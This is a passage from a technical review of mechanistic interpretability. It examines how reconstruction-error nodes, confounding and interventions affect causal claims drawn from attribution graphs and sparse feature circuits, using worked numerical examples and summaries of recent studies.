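Parentless error nodes have become a common default, partly through software such as the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The tool computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token, and it comes with transcoders for models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used it on Qwen-3 models to find features that represent a word the model is about to need, such as a feature for "accountant" that leads the model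 to write "an" instead of "a".

That study describes its edges as exact, given the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. This is true of direct effects in the local replacement model. But the study also measures how much of the total flow from the inputs to the output passes through planning features. If a planning feature acts partly by changing a later error, the measurement misses that part of its effect. The study's suppression experiments do not have this problem. Suppressing the planning features made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct.

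*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to FLUX.1 schnell, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains one feature at one step. Mazur and colleagues store the errors from an ordinary run of the model and use essentially the same error edge as Ameisen and colleagues, with an extra factor for a gate that this model's MLP outputs pass through.

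They also report that target features on the image side received 46% of their input from named features in the pruned graphs, 30% from error nodes and 12% from input embeddings, with the rest lost to thresholds and pruning. Target features on the text side received 84% from named features. The 30% includes contributions from features that the procedure did not have the budget to trace further, so it does not measure reconstruction error alone. But a large part of the input to image features is still unexplained.

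Mazur and colleagues keep all the error nodes when they prune a graph, so the unexplained part stays visible. However, they sum each layer's errors over all positions in the image. An error that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another then appears as zero, although the network may process the two positions quite differently.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tries to reduce the errors by letting a transcoder divide its active features unevenly among layers. Error nodes have less influence with this design than with the other three the paper compares. The graph still has an error node at every layer and token position, and the paper describes these nodes as opaque, so the structure is the same but the unexplained part is smaller.

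Some graphs have no error nodes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, with nodes only for input tokens, active transcoder features and outputs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the same kinds of nodes for a Gemma 3 model that handles images and text, yet claims "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones.

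That claim can hold for a replacement model that runs without error terms, but it can hold for the original model only if the errors are zero or have no effect on later features. In the worked example, a graph without an error node would account for an input of 1 to g, when the true input is 2. The edge from f would still be correct, but nothing in the graph would show that half of the input was missing. Without error nodes, the graph may also describe a model that behaves differently from the one under study.

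*ADAG* (2026) avoids reconstruction error by building its graphs from the model's own MLP neurons instead of a dictionary. It doesn't change how the model computes its output. It changes only the backward pass, where it treats each nonlinearity as a constant multiplier for a given prompt. The method still ignores how features affect attention patterns.

However, neurons are harder to interpret, and a complete graph needs very many of them. Keeping only the most active neurons leaves a new unexplained remainder. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these reduced graphs with transcoder graphs that had the same number of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders left less of the influence unexplained than the neurons did, but another common type of transcoder did not.

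## What happens when error nodes are traced or removed?

The error nodes of an attribution graph have no incoming edges, so the graph cannot show what caused an error. Marks and colleagues use a different kind of circuit graph, the sparse feature circuit, in which error nodes have incoming as well as outgoing edges. Researchers have also removed errors from a running model to see which later features depend on them.

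### Scoring the nodes

Marks and colleagues apply a sparse autoencoder to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. Every feature and every error at each token position becomes a node. They score a node by its effect on a task measure m, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", using pairs of prompts like "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt). The indirect effect of a node a is

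IE(a) = m(clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(clean),

where a_patch is the node's value on the patch prompt. For an error node this value is a whole vector, so the intervention replaces every direction in the error at once.

Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each node. Attribution patching estimates it for all nodes from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

IE(a) ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean).

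The gradient ∇ₐm measures how fast m changes with each coordinate of a on the clean prompt. The estimate fails if this rate changes between the clean and patch values of a. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1), and a is 0 on the clean prompt and 3 on the patch prompt. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives 0. A method based on integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten points between the two values and gives 2.1. In tests on Pythia-70M, attribution patching was generally accurate for both features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients.

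They then average each node's score over the prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose average is far enough from zero. An error node with strong but opposite effects on different pairs can therefore drop out of the circuit.

### Edges into an error

An edge from an earlier node u to a later node d measures the part of u's effect on m that passes directly to d. The calculation moves u to its patch value, holds every node between u and d at its clean value, and finds the effect on m of the resulting change in d. The linear estimate is

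edge(u → d) ≈ ∇_d m · (change in d caused directly by u).

The node d can be an error. In the worked example, u affects a captured feature f = u + p and a missed amount m = u + q, and a later feature is g = 0.5f + m. To avoid confusion, let the task measure here be g itself. Take p = 1 and q = 0 on both prompts, with u = 0 on the clean prompt and u = 1 on the patch prompt. The sparse feature circuit then has these edges:

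- u → f, with value 0.5
- u → error, with value 1

Together they give the correct total effect of 1.5, where the attribution graph gave only 0.5.

When Marks and colleagues calculate the effect of changing a feature, they hold the error at the same layer and position fixed, but they let changes in earlier layers affect it. If they recomputed the error, e = x − x̂, after changing the feature, the change in e would exactly cancel the change in the reconstruction x̂. The activation x would stay the same, and every feature would seem to have no effect.

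An error node can have a score near zero even when an important edge leads into it. For example, one earlier feature might change the error in a way that raises m by 3, while another changes it in a way that lowers m by 3. Both edges are large, but their effects cancel, so the error node's own score is 0.

Tracing an error's causes does not reveal what the error represents. In their circuit diagrams, Marks and colleagues label error nodes by their position and by the groups of features around them. Such a label is a guess, based on the node's neighbours, about what the error represents.

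### Faithfulness

Researchers test a circuit by removing everything outside it. Mean ablation sets a node to its average value over the prompts, which removes what is particular to one prompt but keeps what the prompts have in common. Let m(C) be the average task measure when the nodes outside the circuit C are mean-ablated, m(M) the average for the full model, and m(∅) the average with every node ablated. Then

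faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the model's average score. Faithfulness can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

Marks and colleagues tested circuits for four types of subject–verb agreement, including agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation because early layers mostly process specific tokens, which differed between the prompts used to find the circuits and those used to test them. About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma 2 2B accounted for most of the models' performance. When the nodes were neurons, about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B were needed to account for half of the models' performance.

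The comparison favours the feature circuits because an error node counts as one node but contains a full-length vector. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested the circuits without error nodes.

### Removing errors from different components

Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance and lowered the highest faithfulness a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Marks and colleagues present these results as curves without summary numbers, but they report a related test on ordinary text. For Pythia-70M, they replaced one activation at a time with its reconstruction and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss.

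| Component | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

The reconstructions leave out similar shares of the variance, so the size of the error does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that removing the error from an attention or MLP output affects only one of many additions to the residual stream, whereas removing the residual stream's own error removes whatever the dictionary missed from all the earlier layers.

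The error nodes alone were not enough to perform the task. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance on subject-verb agreement, even with all the error nodes left in place. Both results would follow if the errors affected the verb mainly by changing later features.

The share of the effect that passes through error nodes also depends on the dictionary. Marks and colleagues noticed that this share was smaller in circuits built with better autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided error nodes altogether on the same tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the activities of neurons inside each MLP layer as nodes, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller than using the coordinates of the layer's output, as earlier comparisons had done. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons gave nearly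 perfect faithfulness. Although the model is different, the result suggests that the errors' importance for agreement comes from the dictionaries and that the task itself does not require a large unexplained remainder.

### Errors in Gemma's agreement circuit

A small research team later examined what error nodes do in Gemma 2 2B during subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. The work is preliminary but provides unusually direct evidence about whether errors affect named features. After a prompt like "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a verb that agrees with "girls". The team used the Gemma Scope autoencoders and focused on residual-stream errors. For these nodes, attribution patching scores correlated almost perfectly with the exact indirect effects.

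The team began with the circuit of Marks and colleagues, in a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 25. The most important errors in this circuit are at the last token ("hate" in the example). In the early layers, these errors mostly affect other errors. At layer 17, an error strongly affects a layer-18 feature for plural subjects, the most important feature in the circuit up to that point. The errors' scores then drop sharply, and errors from layer 18 onwards no longer affect any features.

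The team guessed that the errors mattered only because the model needed them to compute the features that appear around layer 18. If so, restoring those features should repair the damage from removing the errors.

### Restoring features after removing errors

The team mean-ablated the last-token residual-stream errors in layers 0 to 23, leaving those in the last two layers intact. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored the features with the highest attribution patching scores in each layer to their values from the undisturbed run.

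| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top feature in layer 18 | Almost unchanged |
| The top 25 in layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| The top 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75–0.9, depending on the variant |
| The top 3 in each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

A small group of features therefore carried the errors' effect, rather than the single plural-subject feature originally guessed. Most of the recovery came from restoring layers 18 to 21, since restoring layers 16 and 17 alone contributed little. The result was similar when the team also ablated the errors at the earlier word "that" and restored attention and MLP features.

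To locate the important errors, the team ablated the errors in four consecutive layers at a time, without restoring anything. Layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and groups that began at layer 18 or later had very little effect. No group of four layers reproduced the full damage, but ablating the errors in layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

Sparing the last two layers affects the result. The team could not find features whose restoration made up for losing the error in layer 25, the final layer, which is unsurprising because that error has no later features to act through. Replacing the layer-24 error with its patch value moved the verb choice in the opposite direction from replacing the other errors.

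### What the restoration shows about causes

The restoration experiment tests for a particular causal structure:

errors in layers 14–17 → features in layers 18–21 → choice of verb

A set of variables screens off a cause from an effect if changing the cause does not change the effect while those variables are held fixed. If the restored features screen off the errors from the output, removing the errors should not change the output as long as the features keep their original values.

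For example, suppose an error has an amount m along a missed direction, two later features g₁ and g₂ both equal m, and the output is y = g₁ + g₂. On one prompt m is 2, and its average over all prompts is 0. Mean-ablating the error reduces y from 4 to 0. Restoring g₁ alone raises y to 2, and restoring both features raises it to 4.

If the error also affects the output directly, so that y = g₁ + g₂ + m, the original output is 6 and restoring both features recovers only 4, or 67%. The remaining third is the error's direct effect, which bypasses the features. In the experiment, recovery to about 1 suggests that little of the effect of the errors in layers 0 to 23 bypassed the restored features.

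The example also shows why restoring one feature may recover so little of the effect. If the effect passed equally through 25 features, restoring one would recover only 4% of it.

Restoring the chosen features to their original values helped, so removing the errors must have changed at least some of those features. If a single error affects several of them, it is an omitted common cause in a graph that shows only the features.

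The team removed the errors of 24 layers together, so the experiment does not establish that a single error directly affects several features. Separate errors might each affect a different feature, or an error might change one feature that then affects the rest. A better test would ablate only the layer-17 error and record the change in every layer-18 feature.

If screening off holds, the errors have no effect on the verb once the features are held fixed. Leaving the errors out of the graph would then not bias the estimated effects of the features on the verb, provided that the graph includes all the features in the group.

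Leaving out part of the group brings the bias back. In the earlier case, g₁ and g₂ each equal m plus independent noise, each has variance 3, and their covariance is 2. If y = g₁ + g₂, a regression of y on g₁ alone gives a slope of 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67, although the true effect of g₁ is 1. A diagram that shows only the plural-subject feature could exaggerate the feature's importance in the same way if a researcher estimated its effect by comparing prompts.

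Restoring late features can also repair almost any earlier damage. The choice between singular and plural may be largely fixed by layer 21, so restoring the features that represent it would help regardless of the cause of the disruption. To show that the errors have a special connection with these features, researchers would need to remove equally important named features from earlier layers and check whether the same restoration worked less well.

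### Why the errors might contain this information

The team's preferred explanation is cross-layer superposition, in which a model can spread the computation of one feature over several layers. Each layer adds a part to the residual stream, and the dictionary detects the feature only when enough parts are present.

For example, suppose that layers 14 to 17 each add 0.25 along the direction of a plural-subject feature, and that each layer's dictionary registers the feature only above 0.9. The total is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 after layers 14, 15 and 16, so their dictionaries register nothing and these partial amounts go into the errors. After layer 17 the total is 1, so the feature appears and the error along this direction disappears. The earlier errors are partial forms of a feature that the dictionary already has, not a new concept, and a graph that omits them is missing part of the path to that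 feature.

The evidence for this account is indirect. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features each read from and write to several layers, and found that many features gradually grew stronger over the layers. They pointed out that a feature might also form in one layer and be amplified in later ones. The team tried to train a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B to test the idea, but many of its features never became active, and they stopped.

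Alternatively, the errors may contain ordinary intermediate features that the dictionaries failed to learn. If those features affect the output both through the named features and by other routes, restoring the named features would repair only part of the damage, as happened with layers 18 and 19. The team doubted this explanation because about twelve dictionaries in a row would have had to miss features for something as common as verb agreement.

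That objection may be too strong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which all the true features were equally common. Three of the four dictionary types, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The twelve failures would also not be independent, since the dictionaries share a design and the residual stream carries the same missed direction from one layer to the next. However, in the earlier test with unequal frequencies, the dictionaries recovered mostly common features, which gives the team's objection some support.

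The team also considered whether the errors contained near-duplicate features. A model may learn a crude way to track the subject early in training and keep it after learning a better one. The dictionary might then represent the better mechanism and leave the older one in the error. The team thought this explanation more likely than ordinary missing features, but they noted that removing the errors did more damage than removing a backup mechanism should.

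Alternatively, the reconstruction without its error may be so unlike a normal activation that later layers cannot process it properly. Restoring features would then repair a disruption that the experiment itself caused. Disruption can't be the whole explanation, because swapping in the error from the other prompt pushes the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must carry some information about the subject. Removing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would help show how much of the damage comes from disruption.

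A separate experiment tested whether errors mainly contain logical combinations of simpler properties, such as whether exactly one of two statements is true of a sentence. Classifiers trained on the errors at first seemed to detect properties slightly better than classifiers trained on the full activation, but the advantage disappeared with a better training method. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that errors consist mainly of such combinations.

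### Problems with the measurements

The faithfulness figures are sensitive to the choice of prompts because the team calculated the ratio for each prompt and then averaged. If the full model scores almost the same as the empty circuit on a prompt, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large. For example, if a circuit recovers 2 out of 4 on one prompt and 1 out of 0.1 on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 10, and their average is 5.25. The definition of Marks and colleagues and the version used by Arora and colleagues instead divide total recovery by total performance, which gives 3/4.1, or 0.73.

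To avoid such outliers, the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model preferred the correct verb by more than 4 on the task measure. On these prompts, the faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes was 0.526, down from 0.833 before filtering. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest, so few individual prompts were near the average. An average near 1 after restoration might also hide large differences between prompts.

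Ablating a few error nodes may also understate their normal importance because of self-repair, in which later components partly take over when an earlier one stops working. This could partly explain why removing four layers' errors did only partial damage.

Setting the errors to zero did more damage than setting them to their averages (mean ablation), while for features the difference was small. The errors therefore seem to contain a substantial part that is nearly constant across the prompts. This part can be necessary for the task, but it cannot be a confounder among these prompts. Mean ablation is the better test for confounding because it removes the variation and leaves the constant part in place.

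Zero ablation gave better results than mean ablation once the team restored features from layer 18 onwards. The team had expected mean ablation to do better and had no explanation for the result. Restoring 100 features in each of layers 16 to 19 was enough to bring faithfulness back to 1. Removing fewer errors did not always raise faithfulness. With 25 features restored per layer, faithfulness was lower when the team stopped ablating errors at layer 18 or 19 than when it continued to layer 23.

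These restoration results all come from one task in one model, and it is unclear whether the same errors matter equally for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* made a similar comparison for circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers. With one common method for finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. If removing the errors in layers 14 to 17 harmed arithmetic as much as it harmed verb agreement, the errors would be important to the model in general, and their effect on agreement would be weak evidence that they contain anything specific to the subject's number.

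## Do interventions on features remove the confounding?

Confounding is most likely when researchers estimate a graph from recorded feature activities alone, because their only evidence is the correlations between features. The edges in attribution graphs come from the weights, and those in sparse feature circuits are estimated from the effects of changing nodes.

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, built such graphs for GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model, to learn which features influence one another as the model processes questions from three reasoning benchmarks. For each question, they averaged the layer-12 activations over all token positions and encoded the average with a sparse autoencoder that had 256 features, with exactly 13 active at a time. They used 300 questions per benchmark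 and kept the 64 features that were active most often.

Let C be a table with one row per question and one column per feature, and let W contain a weight for each possible edge. The method chooses W to minimise

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W).

The first term is the squared error from predicting each feature as a weighted sum of the others. The second pushes weak edges towards zero, and the third penalises cycles:

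h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64.

Here W∘W squares every entry of W. The trace of the exponential counts weighted paths that return to their starting point, so h is zero only if the graph has no cycles. If the only cycle consists of two opposite edges with small weights a and b, h is about (ab)².

Meherab and colleagues describe their method as DAGMA-style, after an algorithm that fits acyclic graphs by continuous optimisation. DAGMA itself penalises cycles with a log-determinant instead of a matrix exponential. The fitted graphs had 226 to 260 edges, about 6% of those possible. The cycle penalty, h, was about 0.0005, which the researchers treat as zero. However, a single pair of edges running in opposite directions between two nodes, each with a weight of 0.15, would produce the same value.

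The graphs differed across benchmarks. LogiQA's was the most chain-like, which the researchers connect with step-by-step deduction, and StrategyQA's had several hubs.

### What the fit assumes about hidden causes

Reading W as a causal graph requires causal sufficiency, meaning that the measured variables have no hidden common causes. FCI represents hidden common causes with bidirected edges, but this method has no equivalent, so it has to explain every correlation with directed edges. Meherab and colleagues list the linear equations, the single layer and the single model among the limitations, but not hidden common causes.

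The earlier features g₁ and g₂ have a common cause, a missed amount m, but neither affects the other. Each equals m plus its own noise and has variance 3, and their covariance is 2. With no edge between them, the squared prediction error averages 3 + 3 = 6 per prompt. An edge with weight 2/3 reduces it to about 4.67, so the fit adds an edge unless the sparsity penalty is very strong.

The direction of that edge is also unreliable. Suppose the noise in g₂ has variance 2 instead of 1, so that g₂ has variance 4. An arrow from g₁ to g₂ leaves an error of 5.67, and the opposite arrow leaves 6. The fit therefore selects the arrow that points to the feature with the larger variance, so rescaling one feature's activities could reverse the arrow.

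All 64 features in this study describe the same averaged vector from a single layer, so they certainly share sources. Two features computed from the same vector do not cause each other, just as a feature and its reconstruction error do not, so the correct causal graph of these 64 features has no arrows. Their correlations come from earlier layers and from properties that the questions share. The limit of 13 active features adds to these correlations, because one feature can become active only if another drops out. The graph omits several things besides reconstruction error, including 192 of the dictionary's own features.

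### An intervention inside the fitted model

Meherab and colleagues tested their graphs by intervening in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. They set feature i's column in C to zero and recalculated the predictions CW. This changes the prediction for feature j by exactly cᵢWᵢⱼ, the recorded activity of feature i multiplied by the fitted weight, so the test can't distinguish false edges from true ones.

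The Causal Fidelity Score compares 20 features that have many outgoing edges with 20 random ones. It divides the effect of each chosen feature by that of a random feature, caps the ratio at 10 and averages the results. Choosing features by their outgoing edges in the graphs scored 5.65, compared with 3.38 for choosing by the variance of their activity, 2.48 for choosing by the size of their activity, and about 1 for choosing at random.

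In a sparse graph, many random features have no outgoing edges, so their effect is zero and the ratio is set to the cap of 10. If this happened in half of the pairs, and the two features had equal effects in the rest, the score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap and therefore call the score a conservative lower bound. But a ratio with a denominator of zero is undefined, so the cap can't understate it. A high score shows that the fitted graph has hubs, but it isn't evidence about what GPT-2 does.

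### Setting a feature by hand

Researchers can avoid this problem by intervening in the network itself. To give a feature the value c, they replace the activation x with

x′ = x + (c − f)d,

where f is the feature's recorded activity and d is its decoder direction. Since x is the sum of fd, the other features' contributions, the offset b and the error e, this operation changes f to c and leaves everything else at that site as it was. Setting c = 0 ablates the feature. Steering adds a fixed amount to f.

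In the worked example, where g = 0.5f + m, regressing g on f gave a slope of 1.0, twice the true effect, because u affects both f and the missed amount m. On the earlier prompt, f is 2, m is 1 and g is 2. If the slope were the true effect, ablating f would lower g by 2, to 0. Ablating f in the network leaves m at 1, so g falls only to 1, which gives the correct effect of 0.5 per unit of f.

The intervention works because it breaks the link between f and u, as Woodward's conditions require. This is a strong reply to the worry about confounding, because an error at the feature's own site cannot bias the measured effect of changing it.

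The operation identifies the total downstream effect of moving the activation along d while the rest of that activation stays fixed. It can't establish that d matches the feature's label, because the decoder may have absorbed part of a missed direction, as in the earlier case with d₁ + 0.5d₂.

### How far observation and intervention diverge

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the two kinds of evidence in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each feature, they regressed the log probability of the correct answer on how far the final token's activation extends along the feature's decoder direction. They also calculated the average gradient in that direction, which estimates the effect of a small push that leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

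The gradient matched the effects of actual small pushes almost exactly. For features that a statistical selection method picked as important, the median gradient was 2.8–4.6% as large as the regression slope. Treating the slope as a causal effect would therefore typically overestimate the effect by a factor of 20 to 35.

Guo and colleagues split the gap between the two estimates into three parts:

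regression's prediction − gradient's prediction = curvature + omitted variables − covariance.

The curvature part arises when the model's response is not a straight line, so that a slope fitted across prompts differs from the average local slope. The omitted-variable part is

(v − u) · γ,

where u now stands for the average change that the intervention makes, v is the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies it across prompts, and γ is the average gradient. In the worked example, raising f by 1 is the change (1, 0) in f and m. Across prompts, m rises by 0.5 on average when f rises by 1, so v is (1, 0.5). The gradient of g is (0.5, 1). The omitted-variable part is therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the whole gap between 1.0 and 0.5.

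In the real models, the median size of this part was 41–59% of the regression slope. This figure includes every direction and token position that tends to change with the feature, whether or not a dictionary captures it, so it does not measure the share due to reconstruction error. The curvature part was larger, at 58–92% of the slope.

The covariance part is zero for steering but can matter for ablation, because setting f to zero makes a larger change on prompts where f is larger. Suppose a feature's activity is 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output responds to it with a slope of 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average change of −1 by the average slope of 0.5 gives an effect of −0.5. The true average effect is −1, so researchers need to calculate the effect for each prompt before averaging.

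Gradients calculated this way had the right sign for 91–97% of the ablations that changed the output, compared with 17–35% for the regression. The regression scored below chance only because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the final token, the only position it reads.

The gradient remained fairly accurate for interventions as large as a feature's highest observed activity, but at five times that size it was off by more than half for most features. The effects of larger interventions therefore have to be measured by running them.

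Guo and colleagues also prove that observational data cannot determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activation in a direction in which the recorded prompts never vary. The data are then compatible with any effect, positive or negative. This generalises the earlier case in which f and m always coincided. Their groups of prompts contained at most eleven activations each, and nearly all of the change made by a typical intervention lay outside the directions in which those activations differed.

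### When f changes a later error

Setting f controls what happens at one site, but the network goes on to compute new errors at later layers, and these can depend on f. Suppose that a layer between f and g also computes

n = 0.4f + r,

where r is independent of f, and that the dictionary for this layer has no feature for n. The later feature is now g = 0.5f + m + n. On the same prompt as before, with r = 0, ablating f gives these results:

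| Case | f | m | n | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| f set to 0 in the network | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| f set to 0 in the local replacement model | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The real effect of f is 0.9 per unit, of which 0.5 is direct and 0.4 goes through n. The attribution graph predicts 0.5 because it treats the error containing n as a constant.

This discrepancy comes from an omitted mediator, n, not from confounding. The researcher chose the value of f, so no common cause links f to g in the experiment, and 0.9 is the correct total effect. The graph's figure of 0.5 is wrong as a total effect, but it is correct as the effect of f when the later error is held fixed.

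Intervening on f removes confounding only from the effects of f, so confounding can remain between the later features. Suppose two of them, h₁ and h₂, both equal n. Ablating f lowers each by 0.8, which a researcher would also expect if f affected h₁ and h₁ affected h₂. Setting h₁ directly would leave h₂ unchanged, showing that h₁ does not affect h₂. Testing a chain of several arrows therefore requires an intervention at each step.

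### Perturbation tests of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether their attribution graphs predict the results of interventions in the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded the change in each later feature's activity. They compared these changes with a measure of influence calculated from the graph. To calculate it, they took the absolute values of the edges, scaled the edges into each node to sum to 1, multiplied the edges along every path from one feature to another, and summed over the paths.

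The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs help to identify which features affect which others, but weaker evidence about the strength of those effects. If a graph predicted effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the real effects were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the rank correlation would be 1 even though every prediction was too low by 0.4. The test also does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones.

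Some of the agreement between the network and the graph is almost guaranteed, because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed during these experiments. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another a linear calculation from known weights. If the graph contains the chain A → B → C, suppressing A will lower B because of this setup, so only the change in C tests the graph.

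The ablation method also hides some omitted mediators. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its full contribution at each of them could double-count its effect. To avoid this, the ablation changed the feature's contribution over a range of three layers and otherwise held the MLP outputs in that range at their recorded values. The reconstruction errors in those layers therefore could not respond to the ablation, so the test could only detect responses from errors in later layers.

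Ameisen and colleagues used coarser interventions in their case studies. They usually changed a whole group of features at once, looked at the direction of the effect, and used the layer range that gave the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activity instead of to zero, although these features are never negative when the model runs normally. They suspect that such strong interventions are necessary because their experiments capture only part of each mechanism.

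Another of their tests is more relevant to the omitted mediator. They made the same change to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how later activations changed in each. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a normalised squared error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the vectors' lengths. Most of the error was therefore in the direction of the change, and the size of the change was about right.

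The agreement became much worse over several layers, and eventually the sizes were wrong too. We would expect this if later errors respond in the original model but stay constant in the replacement. However, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge mainly because the replacement also treats the normalisation denominators as constants. It therefore lacks the damping that occurs in the original model, where a change that makes an activation larger also increases the denominator.

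The results for different dictionary sizes also suggest that reconstruction error is not the only cause of the gap. Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, but with them the directions agreed slightly less over several layers and the magnitudes diverged more. Attention can't explain the gap in this test because both models used the same fixed attention patterns, but it would add to the gap in normal use.

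The published comparison mixes the effect of reconstruction errors with the effect of normalisation. Researchers could separate them by running the original model once with only the later errors held fixed and once with only the normalisation denominators held fixed. The first run would show how much of a feature's effect passes through the errors.

### One prompt and many prompts

Intervening on a component during a single prompt gives its exact effect on that prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a researcher can run a network with and without a change, so the effect of the changed component is fully identifiable. To measure how much such effects vary, they calculated the exact effect of every edge between GPT-2 small's components on each prompt of a task in which the model has to name the right person in a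 short story.

Many of the effects varied widely even though all the prompts came from the same set. Gradient-based approximations had even more relative variation than the exact effects. The resulting circuits also changed when Méloux and colleagues resampled or reworded the prompts or varied the method's settings.

These components were attention heads and MLP layers, not dictionary features, so reconstruction error did not affect the results. Even when perfect interventions remove confounding, the resulting circuit may hold only on average. To support a general claim about a feature's role, researchers need to report how much its effect varies as well as its mean effect.

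### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by the evidence they need. They use Pearl's three levels of causal questions and apply them to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | An activation predicts refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
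| Intervention | Changing the activation changes the refusal rate | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, and it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | A particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered | The change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

By this standard, Causal Concept Graphs provide evidence of association, while ablating a feature provides evidence about an intervention. Joshi and colleagues say that ablating a circuit shows its effect on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

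They also argue that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a specified change to an activation. Because the network is deterministic, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with f set to 0 and observe the result, as Méloux and colleagues point out for single inputs.

The argument is more convincing for claims about concepts. Someone might ask what the model would have done if it had not recognised a request as harmful. Many different changes to the activation could count as removing that recognition. If the dictionary captures only part of the concept, setting its feature to zero leaves the rest in the reconstruction error, so the experiment tests only what happens when part of the concept is removed.

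Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which quantity they want to estimate and which interventions define it. In the extended example, "the effect of f on g" could mean 0.5 or 0.9, depending on whether the later error stays fixed. Two groups could each report a different one of these figures and appear to disagree, even though both are right.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers also state what has to be true for their evidence to support a causal claim. A paper would have to do the following:

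- say in its abstract whether its claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports the claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- test at least one of them, or say what would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed

One assumption they list for sparse autoencoders is "feature completeness", meaning that the dictionary captures all causally relevant features. They argue that papers often report a validation measure, such as faithfulness or the size of an ablation effect, instead of such assumptions. A large ablation effect shows that something changed, but not that the change followed the proposed path.

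Lin and Liu examined ten papers, including the transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues, and found none with a section on identification assumptions. They judged that five treated a validation measure as causal support and three more partly did. They chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two people also found no such section, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper had such a section, so the second audit adds little on this point.

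Lin and Liu also consider objections to the proposal. They say that researchers who see interpretability as engineering can avoid causal language in their papers, in which case the requirement does not apply. Others may think that formal disclosure is premature, but Lin and Liu reply that an intervention depends on assumptions whether or not a paper states them. They accept that the new sections could become boilerplate and suggest that reviewers look for real tests.

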